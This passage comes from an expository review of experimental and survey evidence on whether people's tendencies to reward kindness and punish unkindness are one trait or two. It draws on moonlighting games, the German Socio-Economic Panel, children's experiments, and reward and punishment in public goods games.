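Neither asymmetry settles whether reciprocity is one trait. If everyone weighted unkindness exactly twice as heavily as kindness, the two weights would still correlate perfectly, and one number per person would describe both. A difference in sensitivity to intention would be more informative, because it would suggest that rewarding and punishing depend on different judgements about other people.

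### People and dice

Politicians and business leaders who announce unpopular cuts often say that there is no alternative. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008), in *Testing theories of fairness*, point out that if the public believes this, it can't blame the leaders for bad intentions, so it should resist less. Responders in the ultimatum game behave as this reasoning predicts. In the experiment with the 8–2 split, they rejected it less often when the proposer had no fairer option, and least often, at 9 per cent, when his only alternative was to keep everything.

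In the standard test of intention, some players respond to an outcome that another person chose, and others respond to the same outcome produced by a random device. The part of the response that remains when the outcome is random is a response to the outcome itself, and the rest is a response to intention.

But a device can also seem unfair. If it produces bad outcomes more often than people do, players may be angry about the device, and the comparison will understate how much intentions matter. Falk and colleagues add that some people like to increase the total amount of money. If giving up one unit adds several to someone else's earnings, these people may give it up whether a person or a device helped them, so rewards will seem to depend little on intention.

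The best-known evidence that intentions matter more for unkindness has two problems. *Hurting Hurts More Than Helping Helps* (Offerman, 2002) found that when a choice was intentional, players were 67 per cent more likely to retaliate if it was hurtful, but only 25 per cent more likely to reward it if it was helpful. However, the random device that made the unintentional choices didn't make each choice as often as people did, and rewarding greatly increased the players' total earnings. The second problem is more serious because it could produce the asymmetry.

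Offerman had predicted the result from the self-serving bias, people's habit of crediting themselves when things go well and blaming others when things go badly. A worker who receives a bonus may think she earned it and feel little gratitude, but if she loses it, she blames her manager. The bias could produce the result even if gratitude is as strong a motive as resentment, because people may notice fewer kindnesses than unkindnesses.

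In *An Experimental Study of Asymmetric Reciprocity*, Al-Ubaydli and Lee (2009) fitted Falk and Fischbacher's model, which requires knowing what each player thinks others expect of her. They too found that players were more likely to cut someone's earnings in response to bad intentions than to raise them in response to good ones. But when nobody had caused an inequality, players more often reduced it by raising the lower earnings than by cutting the higher. The results depended somewhat on whether the researchers asked players what they thought the other person expected or told them.

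Several experiments have also found that people's response to kindness hardly depends on whether it was intended. Brülhart and Usunier describe one by Gary Charness, in which workers who received a randomly chosen wage put in slightly more effort on average than workers whose employers had set the wage. Falk and colleagues suspect that experiments of this kind made intentions too hard to see. The first player could be more or less generous but couldn't do any harm, so a generous choice may not have stood out as kind.

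### A game of giving and taking

The moonlighting game, which Klaus Abbink, Bernd Irlenbusch and Elke Renner introduced in 2000, avoids this problem because the first player can either give or take. It also measures both kinds of reciprocity in the same person. In Falk and colleagues' version, each player starts with 12 points, worth one Swiss franc each. The first player can give up to 6 points, which the experimenter triples, or take up to 6, which aren't tripled. The second player can then give points back one for one, or spend points to punish the first player, who loses 3 points for each one spent.

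If the first player gives 6, he has 6 points left and the second player has 30. She can make them equal by returning 12. If he takes 6, he has 18 and she has 6. She can then make them equal only by spending everything she has, which leaves them both with nothing. About a quarter of second players did this.

The 33 people who played second in the main condition said how they would respond to every possible move before they learned which one the first player had made. Their average responses show how much the comparison between responses to kindness and unkindness depends on what a researcher holds equal.

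| | Response to kindness | Response to unkindness |
|---|---|---|
| **First player gives or takes 6: change in his earnings** | +6.55 | −8.09 |
| **First player gives or takes 6: cost to the second player** | 6.55 | about 2.70 |
| **Second player gains or loses 6: change in the first player's earnings** | +1.73 | −8.09 |
| **Second player gains or loses 6: cost to the second player** | 1.73 | about 2.70 |

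(The second player gains 6 when the first player gives 2. The cost of punishing is a third of the damage, which assumes that nobody rewarded the first player for taking.)

When the first player gives or takes 6 points, punishment changes his earnings more than reward does, but reward costs the second player more than twice as much as punishment. These acts affect her unequally, though, because a gift of 6 adds 18 points to her earnings and a theft of 6 removes only 6. When she gains or loses the same amount, she responds more strongly to unkindness on both measures. This comparison seems the fairest to the second player, although a first player who gives only 2 points when he could have given 6 may not look especially kind.

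In the other condition, the experimenter rolled two ten-sided dice in front of each of 23 second players to decide the first player's move. The odds of each move matched how often people had made it in Abbink and colleagues' experiment, and second players in both conditions saw these odds. They therefore had no reason to think the dice were more likely than a person to produce a harsh move. Rewarding the first player also couldn't increase the two players' total, because each point a second player gave up became one point for the first player.

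The asymmetry that Offerman found disappeared once both problems were removed. The average punishment for taking 6 fell from 8.09 points to 1.43 when dice made the decision, and the average reward for giving 6 fell from 6.55 to 1.39. Averaged over all sizes of gift and theft, using dice reduced punishment by 73 per cent and reward by 80 per cent. These results show no sign that intention matters more for unkindness, but the groups are too small to rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

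The remaining responses to moves determined by dice were probably attempts to make earnings more equal. Most players made no such attempt, and the median second player neither rewarded nor punished any such move.

Everyone in the experiment responded to both gifts and thefts, so it also gives evidence on whether the same people reward and punish. Falk and colleagues found no clear pattern in eight of the 33 second players who responded to a person. Of the other 25, 13 both rewarded and punished, seven only rewarded and five only punished. Since 20 of the 25 rewarded and 18 punished, we would expect about 14 to do both even if the two were unrelated, so the 13 who did are not evidence that rewarding and punishing go together. The sample is tiny, and one reward or punishment was enough to classify someone, but the figures fit the near-zero correlations in larger studies.

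Cox, Sadiraj and Sadiraj, in *Implications of Trust, Fear, and Reciprocity for Modeling Economic Behavior*, seem to have found the reverse of Offerman's asymmetry. They ran a moonlighting game with 30 pairs in Amsterdam. A control group started with the same unequal sums, but nobody had given or taken anything. Among people who had received money, 11 of 14 returned some, compared with 4 of 14 in the control group. Among people who had lost money, 5 of 13 paid to punish, compared with 3 of 13. Only the first difference was statistically significant.

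This is weak evidence that intentions matter less for unkindness. Each group had only 13 people, so even a difference of eight punishers to three would not have been significant in a simple comparison of the counts. The unkindness was also much smaller than the kindness, because a first player could take at most €5 but could add €30 to the second player's money. All five people who received €30 returned between €10 and €20, while none of the five in the control group with the same sums gave anything.

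### When getting even pays

Boaz Keysar and colleagues (2008), in *Reciprocity Is Not Give and Take*, compared how strongly people respond to giving and to taking. Suppose a partner who has $100 gives you $50, or you have $100 and a partner takes $50. Either way, each of you ends up with $50. In five experiments with dictator games, people repaid giving roughly equally, but they responded more selfishly to taking, even when the outcome was the same. Taking also tended to escalate. Further tests suggested that gaining or losing money didn't fully explain the difference, so the meaning people attached to the act probably mattered.

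The economists Sebastian Kube, Michel Maréchal and Clemens Puppe found a similar difference in the workplace. In *Do Wage Cuts Damage Work Morale* (2013), they hired people for a temporary job and paid some of them less than they expected and others more. The wage cut reduced output by over 20 per cent, and the effect lasted. An equally large raise had no effect on output. The workers could have worked harder, since others produced considerably more when their pay depended on their output.

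In both settings, returning an unkindness benefits the person who returns it, so these results may not show that people punish more strongly than they reward, though they are often read that way. A dictator who responds selfishly keeps more money, and a worker on a fixed wage who slows down saves effort, whereas returning a kindness takes money or effort. Someone who cared equally about returning both would therefore return unkindness more strongly. Selfish people who had been restraining themselves out of politeness might also treat a wage cut as an excuse to slow down.

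In a field experiment cited by Bruhin and colleagues, Stefano DellaVigna and colleagues estimated how much workers cared about their employers' earnings. They found that negative reciprocity wasn't necessarily stronger than positive reciprocity.

### Separate weights at the same prices

A fair comparison of strength would offer people the same choices, at the same prices, after a kindness and after an unkindness. Bruhin and colleagues did almost exactly this, with a model that gives each kind of reciprocity its own parameter:

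utility = (1 − w) × own payoff + w × the other's payoff

Here w is the weight a person puts on someone else's payoff. Its starting value depends on whether she is behind or ahead of the other person. The researchers then add γ if he has been kind to her, or δ if he has been unkind. Positive reciprocity means γ is above zero, and negative reciprocity means δ is below zero. She will pay up to w ÷ (1 − w) dollars to raise his payoff by $1. If w is negative, she will pay to lower it.

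The researchers estimated these values from the choices of 160 students in Zurich, who came to the laboratory twice, three months apart. In each session, the students chose 39 times between two ways of dividing money with a stranger who had done nothing to them. They then made the same choices after the stranger had been kind, and again after he had been unkind. Since only the stranger's earlier behaviour differed, any change in a student's choices had to come from reciprocity.

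For example, a kind stranger turns down 550 points for the student and 530 for himself. He lets her choose either 1,050 for her and 270 for him or 690 for her and 390 for him. An unkind stranger turns down 590 for her and 880 for himself. He makes her choose either 450 for her and 1,020 for him or 210 for her and 720 for him.

Bruhin and colleagues also used a statistical procedure to sort the students into types, without defining the types in advance. Three types described the data best. In the table, the first figure in each pair comes from the first visit and the second from the visit three months later.

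| | Share of students | Effect of kindness (γ) | Effect of unkindness (δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strongly altruistic** | 41%, 36% | 0.151, 0.099 | −0.053, −0.082 |
| **Moderately altruistic** | 47%, 54% | −0.001, −0.005 | −0.027, −0.019 |
| **Averse to being behind** | 12%, 10% | 0.170, −0.028 | −0.077, −0.015 |
| **All students together** | 100% | 0.072, 0.029 | −0.042, −0.043 |

(The figures for students who are averse to being behind are too imprecise to distinguish from zero.)

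For the students as a whole, kindness had the larger effect on the first visit and unkindness on the second. Bruhin and colleagues write that the parameter for positive reciprocity was higher on both visits, with p-values below 0.001. But they tested whether γ and δ are equal, and a positive γ is always higher than a negative δ. A comparison of their sizes, treating the errors in the two estimates as independent, shows no clear difference on either visit. Positive and negative reciprocity were about equally strong, and the effect of kindness was less stable over time.

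The moderately altruistic students, roughly half the total, became slightly less generous after an unkindness but no more generous after a kindness, which is hard to reconcile with a single weight for both kinds of reciprocity. The strongly altruistic students responded to both kindness and unkindness, which could suggest that the two kinds of reciprocity go together across these types. However, the types differ mainly in how much they care about other people's earnings in general, and individual estimates of γ and δ didn't cluster by type.

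The size of δ matters as much as its sign. When ahead, the average student would pay about 33 cents to give a stranger $1. If he had been kind, she would pay up to 50 cents, and if he had been unkind, about 26 cents. Even when she was behind an unkind stranger, the estimates imply that she would still pay 5 or 6 cents to help him. So the average student's "negative reciprocity" was a reduction in generosity, with no willingness to harm. The students who were averse to being behind would pay to harm someone richer, but they would do so whether or not he had been unkind. By the model's own formula, they would spend about 30 cents to take away $1. (Bruhin and colleagues give 78 cents, which doesn't fit their estimate.)

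These students could still be vengeful. On the second visit they played two more games, in which each point they spent could raise or lower another player's earnings by 10 points. In one game, the other player had first chosen either 600 points each or 900 for himself and 300 for the student. On average, all three types punished unkind choices in these games, although the model predicted that the two altruistic types never would. The low price of punishment can't explain why the altruistic types punished, because someone who puts any positive weight on another person's earnings wouldn't reduce them even for free.

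Bruhin and colleagues suggest that taking 900 points when an equal split was available looked much more unfair than anything in the earlier choices, none of which included an equal split. If so, their estimates of δ are too low to describe responses to obvious unkindness. Their estimates of γ may also be too low for obvious kindness, since in a set of trust games two of the three types repaid trust more often than the model predicted.

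Neither positive nor negative reciprocity is likely to be stronger in all these situations. Negative reciprocity usually seems stronger when retaliation is cheap or profitable, or when the first player has plainly taken something. When rewarding and punishing cost the same and the provocation is milder, the difference largely disappears. Researchers comparing the strength of the two should therefore also measure how kind or unkind people think each act was, as Bruhin and colleagues recommend.

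### Children who refuse and children who repay

If rewarding and punishing rest on different judgements, children might learn one before the other. They seem to learn to refuse a bad deal early. *The Development of Theory of Mind and Positive and Negative Reciprocity in Preschool Children* (Schug, Takagishi and colleagues, 2016) cites experiments in which four-year-olds turned down divisions that gave them less than another child. Matching a partner's helpful choices developed more gradually, becoming more common between ages three and seven and a half.

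Schug and colleagues tested whether repaying kindness requires an understanding of other people's minds. They showed 104 Japanese preschoolers a cartoon in which a girl puts a ball in a chest and leaves, and a boy then moves the ball. They then asked each child where the girl would look for it when she came back. About half the children correctly said the chest, which shows they understood that someone can believe something false.

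The children then played an ultimatum game in pairs, with two fruit-scented erasers to divide. Responders could accept an offer by lifting a tray, or reject it by pressing a lever that sent both erasers to the experimenter. Afterwards, each responder received two more erasers and decided whether to share them with the child who had made the offer.

Responders rejected eight of the 25 unfair offers. Those who understood false beliefs were no more likely to reject them than those who didn't, and may have been less likely. But they were much more likely to share in return when the other child had shared, even after the researchers controlled for age. When the other child had kept both erasers, understanding false beliefs made no clear difference to sharing.

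Children in the experiment had to give up an eraser they could have taken home in order to share, but those who received an unfair offer had no erasers to lose by rejecting it. Understanding other minds may therefore matter for giving something up rather than for returning kindness, so the results don't establish that gratitude requires this understanding while revenge doesn't. Schug and colleagues themselves point to studies in which toddlers, who had nothing to give up, behaved well towards helpful characters and badly towards unhelpful ones.

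Children's refusals may also have little to do with blame. In experiments with participants aged 10 to 20, which Schug and colleagues also describe, the younger participants were more likely to reject unfair offers even when the proposer hadn't meant to be unfair. A four-year-old who refuses an unfair offer may therefore dislike getting less without resenting the child who made it. On this evidence, children start refusing unfair offers before they start giving something up to repay a kindness, but it isn't clear that these early refusals are negative reciprocity.

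Adults don't seem to need more thought to repay kindness than to repay unkindness. In *Willing and able to reciprocate*, Kassner predicted that people would return bad treatment automatically, but would return good treatment mainly when they had the mental capacity to think carefully. His three studies, one of which gave participants a distracting mental task, didn't support the predictions about careful thinking. Understanding other minds may help children learn to repay favours without making later repayments take more effort.

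## Who scores high on each kind, and how their lives differ

Among Schug and colleagues' preschoolers, understanding other minds was associated with repaying a kindness but not with rejecting a bad offer. Differences like this are evidence for two dispositions, independent of any correlation between rewarding and punishing. If questions about gratitude and revenge both measure a single tendency to respond in kind, a group with more of that tendency should score higher on both.

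The near-zero correlations in questionnaires could arise because one of the two scores is mostly noise. This test also gives a reason to doubt that, since noise wouldn't differ between old and young people, or between people with and without jobs.

However, the wish to look good can produce the same pattern. It raises positive scores and lowers negative ones, and it may also make people overstate their happiness. Suppose it correlates at 0.30 with the positive score, −0.30 with the negative score and 0.30 with reported happiness. Reported happiness will then correlate at 0.09 with positive reciprocity and −0.09 with negative reciprocity, even if they are otherwise unrelated. Real warmth towards other people could have the same effect.

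A third variable of this kind constrains the sizes of the links as well as their signs. If it affects both scores equally but in opposite directions, any trait connected to the scores only through that variable will have equal and opposite links to them. If it affects the negative score twice as strongly, each trait's link with the negative score will be twice as large as its link with the positive score. One bias can therefore explain several pairs of opposite links only if the ratio between the two links is the same in every pair.

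### Sex, age and height

The German Socio-Economic Panel first included six questions about favours and revenge in 2005, and 20,774 adults answered all of them on a scale from 1 to 7. Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2006) used the answers to study who scores high on each kind of reciprocity in *Success and Prevalence of Homo Reciprocans*, a draft of an article published in 2009. Like Egloff and colleagues, who used the same panel, they found almost no correlation between the two scores (0.024).

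The table gives each difference in standard deviations, using the values that *Homo Reciprocans Revisited* (Zheng, 2017) reports for the same survey (0.91 points for the positive score and 1.46 for the negative).

| | Positive reciprocity | Negative reciprocity |
|---|---|---|
| **Women compared with men** | +0.04 | −0.26 |
| **People 40 years older** | +0.13 | −0.30 |
| **People 10 cm taller** | +0.03 | −0.01 |

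(Each row holds the other two characteristics constant. The last figure is indistinguishable from zero.)

Dohmen and colleagues argue from these differences that the two kinds are fundamentally different traits. The differences by sex and age support this. Height doesn't, although they count it as evidence because it predicts only the positive score. After they adjust for education, family and occupation, each extra centimetre of height is associated with a positive reciprocity score 0.003 points higher and a negative score 0.002 points higher. The second figure isn't statistically significant, but it is too imprecise to distinguish from the first.

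Together, the three characteristics explain only about 3 per cent of the variation in negative reciprocity and less than 1 per cent in positive reciprocity.

Taking revenge can't change a person's age or height, so reverse causation isn't a problem here. But a single survey can't separate the effects of ageing from differences between generations. People who were 70 in 2005 had grown up during or just after the war, and may have been less vengeful all their lives. Zheng gives the averages for 2010, when the panel survey repeated the questions. The negative average had fallen by 0.08 points, about what five years of ageing would predict. The positive average had also fallen, by 0.07 points, although ageing should have raised it slightly. The two surveys didn't cover exactly the same people, so neither change is good evidence about ageing.

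Women might also be as vengeful as men but less willing to admit it. To check whether the questionnaire reflects behaviour, Dohmen and colleagues compared their results with an experiment in which German adults played a trust game for real money. Older people and married people, who scored higher on positive reciprocity, also returned more money. Women didn't return more than men, which is unsurprising because their scores differ so little. This comparison supports only the positive reciprocity score. For negative reciprocity, where the differences between groups are largest, Dohmen and colleagues could cite only a study that linked testosterone to rejecting unfair offers.

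Some groups score lower than others on both kinds of reciprocity. People still in school or university scored 0.20 points lower on each than otherwise similar people. They may be less reciprocal in general, or more reluctant to choose high numbers. If they are less reciprocal, laboratory experiments, which mostly recruit students, will tend to underestimate both kinds of reciprocity.

Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2008) found in *Representative trust and reciprocity* that people who trust others more report less negative reciprocity, while trust is only weakly correlated with positive reciprocity.

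### Work, friends and satisfaction

Dohmen and colleagues then related the two scores to people's working lives, friendships and happiness. The first two columns of figures show the difference associated with one extra point on each scale. Scores vary more on the negative scale, so one point there is a smaller difference relative to the spread of scores. The last two columns therefore compare people one standard deviation apart.

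| | Positive: one point | Negative: one point | Positive: one standard deviation | Negative: one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hours worked per week** | +0.22 | (−0.03) | +0.20 | (−0.05) |
| **Chance of having worked overtime last month** | +2.1 points | −1.2 points | +1.9 points | −1.8 points |
| **Monthly earnings** | +2.0% | (+0.6%) | +1.8% | (+0.9%) |
| **Chance of being unemployed** | −1.0 points | +0.7 points | −0.9 points | +1.0 points |
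| **Number of close friends** | +0.22 | −0.08 | +0.20 | −0.11 |
| **Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10** | +0.17 | −0.10 | +0.16 | −0.15 |

(Figures in brackets are indistinguishable from zero. "Points" in the rows on overtime and unemployment are percentage points.)

These differences are modest. An extra point of positive reciprocity goes with almost as much extra life satisfaction as being married (0.20 points), while being unemployed goes with 1.12 points less. People who score high on negative reciprocity also took somewhat more sick leave in 2003 and 2004. That link is only borderline significant in each year, and some of the extra leave could be due to illness rather than retaliation against an employer.

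Positively reciprocal people earn more because they work longer hours. When Dohmen and colleagues hold hours constant, their earnings advantage shrinks from 2.0 to 0.5 per cent and is no longer significant, and they earn no more per hour than other people. Dohmen and colleagues suggest that grateful workers repay good wages with longer hours. But the data would look the same if diligent people worked longer, earned more as a result and also tended to return favours.

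For life satisfaction, unemployment and overtime, the figures in the last two columns are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign. A third variable that raised one score and lowered the other by the same amount would produce this pattern. Agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability are obvious candidates because all three go with less self-reported negative reciprocity and, according to *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games*, they also predict work effort, unemployment and wellbeing.

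But the same variable can't also explain the differences between men and women. The sex difference in the negative score is about six times as large as the difference in the positive score, while both scores' links with life satisfaction are about equal. So at least two separate influences must affect the scores. These could be gratitude and vengefulness, or they could be warmth and a reluctance among women to admit to wanting revenge.

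Several studies that controlled for how people use rating scales failed to find the link psychologists had long expected between extraversion and happiness, according to the blog Replication Index. The links between reciprocity and life satisfaction need the same check. The link with unemployment is less open to this objection, because people are less likely to misreport whether they have a job than how happy they are.

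### Does unemployment make people vengeful?

Dohmen and colleagues give several reasons why reciprocity might affect employment. A worker who feels compelled to respond to an injustice may quit over it, or may retaliate by shirking, which gives her employer a reason to dismiss her. A grateful worker may find it easier to keep a job. In an experiment they describe, employers and workers could choose whether to stay together, and the relationships that lasted began with generous wages and hard work.

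Unemployment could also change how people score. Someone who has lost her job may feel seriously wronged, and after a year of rejected applications she may have fewer favours to return and less money to return them with. She would then score higher on revenge and lower on gratitude.

A small effect of unemployment on reciprocity would be enough to produce the German figures. If a tenth of the people in the analysis were unemployed, roughly Germany's rate at the time, unemployment would need to raise the average negative score by only about 0.17 points on the seven-point scale and lower the average positive score by about 0.09. Poor health could also explain the figures, because healthier people reported more positive and less negative reciprocity, and the analysis of unemployment didn't adjust for health.

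Dohmen and colleagues took the number of close friends from the 2003 survey and the reciprocity scores from the 2005 survey, so they measured the supposed effect two years before the supposed cause. This matters more if reciprocity changes over time, and Zheng reports that people's positive scores in 2005 and 2010 correlated at only 0.37, and their negative scores at 0.48. Much of that instability is probably noise, since a three-question scale is not very reliable, but the correlations are low enough that reciprocity could also have changed considerably.

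Other personality traits seem to change when people lose their jobs. PsyPost's *Basic personality changes linked to unemployment, study finds* describes such research and quotes one of the researchers calling for more support for unemployed people to prevent these changes. A direct test for reciprocity would follow people who had jobs in 2005. If vengefulness causes unemployment, those with high negative reciprocity scores should lose their jobs more often. If unemployment causes vengefulness, the scores of those who lost their jobs should rise by 2010.

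### Fair wages and a lost pension

People high in positive reciprocity should work hardest for employers who treat them well, whereas merely diligent people should work hard for anyone. In an article published in 2009, Dohmen and colleagues tested this by asking workers whether their pay was fair. According to Zheng's summary, workers who considered their pay fair were 3.8 per cent more likely to work overtime if they scored one point higher on positive reciprocity. Among workers who considered their pay unfair, there was no significant link between positive reciprocity and overtime.

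Workers high in negative reciprocity were less likely to work overtime, but only among those who considered their pay fair. The theory predicts instead that they would hold back effort when they felt underpaid. Because workers who felt fairly paid had nothing to avenge, a general tendency to be irritable or uncooperative might explain the result better than revenge.

Zheng replaced workers' opinions of their pay with an estimate of what people with similar jobs, education and experience earned. Workers paid more than this estimate earned about a third more on average. At that level, each extra point of positive reciprocity went with roughly 50 more minutes of unpaid overtime a month, on top of any link among workers who earned the expected amount. That is about an eighth of the 6.7 hours of unpaid overtime the average worker did each month. Among workers who earned less than expected, negative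 reciprocity made almost no difference to unpaid overtime.

The positive result is better evidence of reciprocity than a simple link with working hours, but it doesn't establish causation, since an employer may pay someone more than similar workers because she already works unpaid overtime. Zheng also found that positively reciprocal workers were more satisfied with their jobs and negatively reciprocal workers less satisfied, whatever their relative pay. This suggests that mistreatment by employers doesn't fully explain the negatively reciprocal workers' dissatisfaction, because if it did, the poorly paid among them should have been the least satisfied.

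Age also helps distinguish gratitude from self-interest. A young worker may repay a generous employer because she hopes for promotion, but someone about to retire has little to gain. Using the German panel again, Fahn, Schade and Schüßler (2017) found that positive reciprocity was more strongly linked to effort among older workers. This fits the idea that the questions measure intrinsic rather than instrumental reciprocity.

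The best evidence on negative reciprocity at work comes from a 2006 Dutch pension reform. Public-sector workers born on or after 1 January 1950 lost a substantial part of their pension rights, while slightly older colleagues kept theirs. Montizaan, Cörvers and colleagues compared men born in 1950 with slightly older men in *Negative reciprocity and retrenched pension rights* (2013). The reform reduced job motivation more among men who scored high on negative reciprocity.

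Men born a few weeks apart should be alike in most other ways, so the reform itself probably caused the loss of motivation. The effect also varied in ways that suggest resentment. Montizaan and colleagues found that it was larger among vengeful men who had just missed the cut-off and among those with many unaffected colleagues. It was also larger for employees of the national government, who had more reason to blame their employer.

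Still, chance determined only which men had their pensions cut. Vengeful men may also differ from others in temperament or in how they view their employer, and either difference could have made them react more strongly. The study also measured how motivated the men said they were rather than how much work they withheld.

Zheng's vengeful workers may have failed to react to low pay because they didn't know their pay was low. Few people know what others across the country with the same education and experience earn. But a Dutch official who had lost part of his pension and sat beside a colleague who hadn't could see both the harm and who was responsible.

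Reciprocity seems to matter less than trust among people who run their own businesses. In *Trust, Positive Reciprocity, and Negative Reciprocity*, Caliendo, Fossen and Kritikos (2010) examined whether the German panel's scores predicted who ran a business and who gave one up. Their main finding was that entrepreneurs were more trusting than employees but much less trusting than managers. In *Personality Characteristics and the Decision to Become and Stay Self-Employed* (2014), they found that agreeableness affected whether people left self-employment, while openness and extraversion affected whether they entered it. Agreeableness could therefore explain part of any link between reciprocity and business survival.

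### Not exploiting and not retaliating

The most common model of personality, the Big Five, puts honesty and forgiveness together under agreeableness. This helps explain why agreeable people report more gratitude and less vengefulness. A rival model, HEXACO, has six dimensions and separates honesty from forgiveness. People high in Honesty-Humility don't exploit others even when they could get away with it. People high in HEXACO Agreeableness are patient and forgiving, and keep cooperating with people who have treated them badly.

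Someone can be high in one trait and low in the other. For example, a bookkeeper may never steal from her firm but refuse to forgive a colleague who took credit for her work. The two traits correlated at only 0.19 and 0.31 in the two samples that Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie studied in *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games*.

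Earlier research finds that people high in HEXACO Agreeableness report less negative reciprocity and accept more unfair offers in the ultimatum game, while people high in Honesty-Humility return more money in the trust game. They return more no matter how much the first player entrusted to them, which suggests steady kindness rather than gratitude. The HEXACO findings are good evidence that not exploiting people and not retaliating against them are different traits, but weaker evidence on whether gratitude and vengefulness are.

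Zhao and colleagues tested for both kinds of reciprocity in two experiments, with 304 and 256 North Americans recruited online. In one game, participants divided $10 between themselves and a partner. In another, they received a fixed $5 and chose how much the partner would get, from $0 to $10. They played each game with a partner they knew nothing about, one who had helped them by turning down an option that would have left them with nothing, and one who had hurt them by turning down an option that would have paid them more.

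The first experiment used imaginary money. Participants gave an average of $5.54 to unknown partners, $5.98 to helpful ones and $5.46 to hurtful ones. The amounts given to unknown and hurtful partners did not differ significantly. The second used real money but much smaller sums. When dividing ten points worth 10 cents each, participants gave 3.20 points to unknown partners, 3.74 to helpful ones and 3.28 to hurtful ones. When giving was free, the partner's behaviour made no significant difference.

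Both experiments found positive but not negative reciprocity, even though participants could have punished a hurtful partner for free in one game and at a profit in the other. Zhao and colleagues see this as evidence that the two kinds are independent.

The hurtful partners had only prevented a larger gain, though, as the researchers acknowledge, and participants might have thought it fair for a partner to refuse a split of $15 for the participant and $10 for the partner. A partner who refused also gave up a certain $10 and let the participant decide how much the partner would get, which looks more like trust than malice. Helpful partners had saved participants from ending up with nothing. A single trait could produce these results if participants saw real kindness in the helpful partners and hardly any unkindness in the hurtful ones.

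Men's and women's choices in the first experiment also fit a single trait better than the German survey results do. Men gave helpful partners $0.60 more than unknown ones and hurtful partners $0.29 less. Women gave helpful partners $0.31 more and hurtful partners $0.09 more. Men were therefore more reciprocal in both directions in these imaginary games, whereas in the survey women had slightly higher positive scores than men and much lower negative ones.

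No personality trait consistently predicted how much participants changed their giving in response to a partner's behaviour. In the first experiment, people high in Honesty-Humility were more generous than others to partners who had hurt them, but this pattern disappeared when the money was real. Zhao and colleagues had also expected people high in HEXACO Agreeableness to retaliate less, but found no such difference. Participants on average didn't retaliate at all, so there may have been little vengefulness for Agreeableness to reduce.

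## Effects of rewarding and punishing on cooperation and conflict

Under the common-causes claim, rewarding and punishing have the same consequences as well as the same causes. Group experiments are a cleaner test of this than studies of individual lives, because experimenters can let people reward one another, punish one another or do both, and then measure how much money they earn.

Rewarding and punishing can each make cooperation worthwhile. In the four-player public goods game described earlier, a player who contributes all 20 of her tokens ends up 12 worse off than if she had kept them. The others can make contributing the better option for her by giving her more than 12 tokens when she contributes, or by taking more than 12 away when she doesn't. Suppose they give or take 15 tokens, and that doing so costs them 5.

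Rewarding is expensive when cooperation is common, because every contribution has to be rewarded. If all four players contribute, they spend 20 tokens a round on rewards for as long as the game lasts, whereas a threat of punishment costs nothing if everyone believes it. Punishing is expensive when cooperation is rare. If all four free ride, nobody has earned a reward, but punishing everyone costs 20 tokens and destroys another 60.

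Rewarding and punishing each take 5 tokens from the payer, but the reward makes this group 10 tokens richer overall, while the punishment makes it 20 poorer. Not every reward creates wealth, though. Ruth's drive to the airport may have benefited her neighbour far more than it inconvenienced her, but if she had handed him £20, he would have gained exactly what she lost.

### Effects on contributions

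Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange's *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (2011) combined 187 comparisons between groups that had an incentive to cooperate and groups that didn't. Punishment raised cooperation by 0.70 standard deviations and reward by 0.51, a difference that could be due to chance. Both effects were much larger in repeated games (0.87 for punishment and 0.81 for reward) than in games played once (0.32 and 0.16).

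Many of these incentives did not involve reciprocity, because in 83 of the comparisons an outside authority, usually the experimenter, imposed them. Incentives worked better when somebody had to pay to give them, especially rewards (0.97, compared with 0.32 for free ones). Balliet and colleagues suggest that paying shows a sincere wish to help the group. However, the 0.97 figure comes from only eight studies, and the review left out conditions that offered both rewards and punishments.

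Experiments that offered both rewards and punishments have produced conflicting results on whether the two work better together. In *The Carrot or the Stick* (Andreoni, Harbaugh and Vesterlund, 2002), a proposer divided $2.40 with a responder he would never meet again. Some responders could then pay to raise the proposer's earnings, some could pay to lower them, and some could do either. The option to reward raised proposers' offers only a little, the option to punish raised them somewhat more, and the two options together raised them a great deal. One explanation is that the threat of punishment deters the meanest offers, but only a possible reward gives proposers a reason to offer more than the minimum.

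Rand, Dreber and colleagues (2009), in *Positive Interactions Promote Public Cooperation*, found no such benefit from combining reward and punishment. They had 192 people play 50 rounds of the public goods game in groups of four. After each round, some groups could pay 4 tokens to give a particular player 12, some could pay 4 to take 12 away, and some could do either. Contributions declined in groups that could do neither, while the other three versions kept contributions high about equally well.

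When people could both reward and punish, groups that were more likely to reward good contributors also contributed more, while punishing low contributors made no detectable difference. This comparison covers only ten groups, and cooperative people may simply reward more. However, the link between rewarding and contributing remained after the researchers controlled for each group's first-round contributions.

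The length of the relationship probably explains much of the disagreement. The players in Andreoni and colleagues' experiment met only once, so a player who gave a reward could get nothing back for it later. In Rand and colleagues' groups, each player kept the same identifying number from round to round and could come to expect 12 tokens a round from each of the others. Withholding that reward costs her 12 tokens and saves the other player 4. Players who can only give rewards can therefore also punish cheaply by withholding them, provided they will meet again.

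In an experiment published in 2007, Sefton, Shupp and Walker shuffled the players' identifying numbers every round, so nobody could keep track of who deserved a reward, and people gradually stopped giving them. Balliet and colleagues calculated that rewards raised contributions by 0.87 standard deviations in that experiment and punishment by 0.32, but neither estimate is precise enough to distinguish from zero.

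Pairs of players can also keep rewarding each other when contributions to the common project collapse, as three of the six pairs did in one of Rand and colleagues' reward-only groups.

Rewards did much worse when people could choose which community to join. Gürerk (2007), in *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas*, includes an experiment he published with Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach in 2006. In each of 30 rounds, 84 participants chose between a community whose members could reward and punish one another and one whose members could do neither. The share choosing the community with rewards and punishments rose from 37 per cent at first to 93 per cent in the last round. By then its members contributed an average of 19.4 tokens out of 20, while the few people left in the other community contributed nothing.

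Some of this gap reflects who joined each community. Nearly half of those who chose sanctions in the first round contributed at least 15 tokens straight away, compared with 11 per cent of those who didn't. But the rules also changed individuals' behaviour. When people moved into the community with sanctions, 80 per cent raised their contributions, and 27 per cent went from contributing nothing to contributing everything.

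Most newcomers also started punishing at once, although they could have earned more by leaving it to others. Gürerk attributes this to conformity. If he is right, a community's habits can lead people to contribute and punish even if they had shown no sign of doing either, so we can't assume that everyone who does both has a disposition to do so.

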